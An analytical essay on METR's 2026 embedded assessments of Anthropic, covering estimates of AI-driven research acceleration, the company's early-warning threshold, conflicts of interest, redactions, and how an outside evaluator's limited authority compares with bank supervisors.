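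The dispute over the next report was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August the company told the public that AI had accelerated it considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

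The public sentence may have been true, but it would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

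### The November assessment

METR published its own estimate the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa adds that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, although METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

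Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of their evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

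Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run. A less independent reviewer might have been tempted to use the larger number, or to ignore the question because the number looked absurd.

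METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. That figure is uncertain enough that informed people could put it above or below two. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the company had already crossed its threshold.

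On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, the company had published a document in which it judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research and the document concerned a single model.

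The dates do not establish that METR's challenge produced the announcement. Anthropic had already warned in its previous filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 2 November, three days before METR published. METR had been working inside the company since August, so its findings could have influenced that wording too, but Anthropic's own forecasts may have led it to the same conclusion independently.

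### Payment, friendships and future access

In the November assessment, METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which auditors paid by the companies they audit have never entirely avoided, but others remain. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants the access it needs.

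In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The ties are real, and disclosing them does not remove them. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR published either of its November reviews. Under the 2011 guidance, independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and by that test METR did better than Gyges expected. It objected to the wording of the company's public estimate and told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. JPMorgan's reviewers were formally more independent but less willing to object.

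### More access and more redaction

METR's arrangements with Anthropic changed substantially within a few months. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more generous terms.

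| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section, October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, no changed conclusions |
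| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the strongest formal control over the October review and did not use it. In November it gave up much of that control but removed far more material. An auditor who learns more will usually have more that it cannot publish, and the November team had seen the data that Anthropic most wanted to keep from its competitors, while the October reviewers had seen only a written report.

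Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, particularly when the risk under discussion is that AI research is moving too fast, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the redactions protect its commercial lead. The company alone decided what to remove. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

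METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it. METR conceded that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and if its staff misread that evidence, nobody else outside Anthropic can correct them.

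Banks also keep validation reports confidential, but bank examiners can read them. No public authority had a comparable role in METR's assessment. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version of the assessment. An easier option would be to let a second evaluator see the same data and write its own conclusions. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

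### Whether an outside auditor can force a change

In a September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The two have similar access. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and office space. But they don't have similar authority, because METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, while a bank cannot make its supervisors leave and their legal powers do not depend on its consent.

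In the November assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR reported this but could not insist on the check. A bank's validator who met the same refusal could escalate it to senior management, and a bank that followed the doctrine would not use the model until someone had settled the matter.

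METR's influence therefore comes almost entirely from publishing its findings. That influence can be considerable when a company is about to sell shares to the public and has made promises that outsiders can compare with its conduct. But it works only if investors, legislators, customers or others read the findings and care enough to act. It is also slow. METR's judgment that the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold reached the public in November, when Anthropic already had newer models.

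A bank that buys a language model is one of those customers, and a large bank has some bargaining power. Its contract could require the vendor to admit an outside evaluator, let the evaluator disclose any refusal or redaction, and repair serious failures by a fixed date or lose the bank's business. The bank would then have a challenger with more access than its own staff could get, and it could act on the evaluator's findings.
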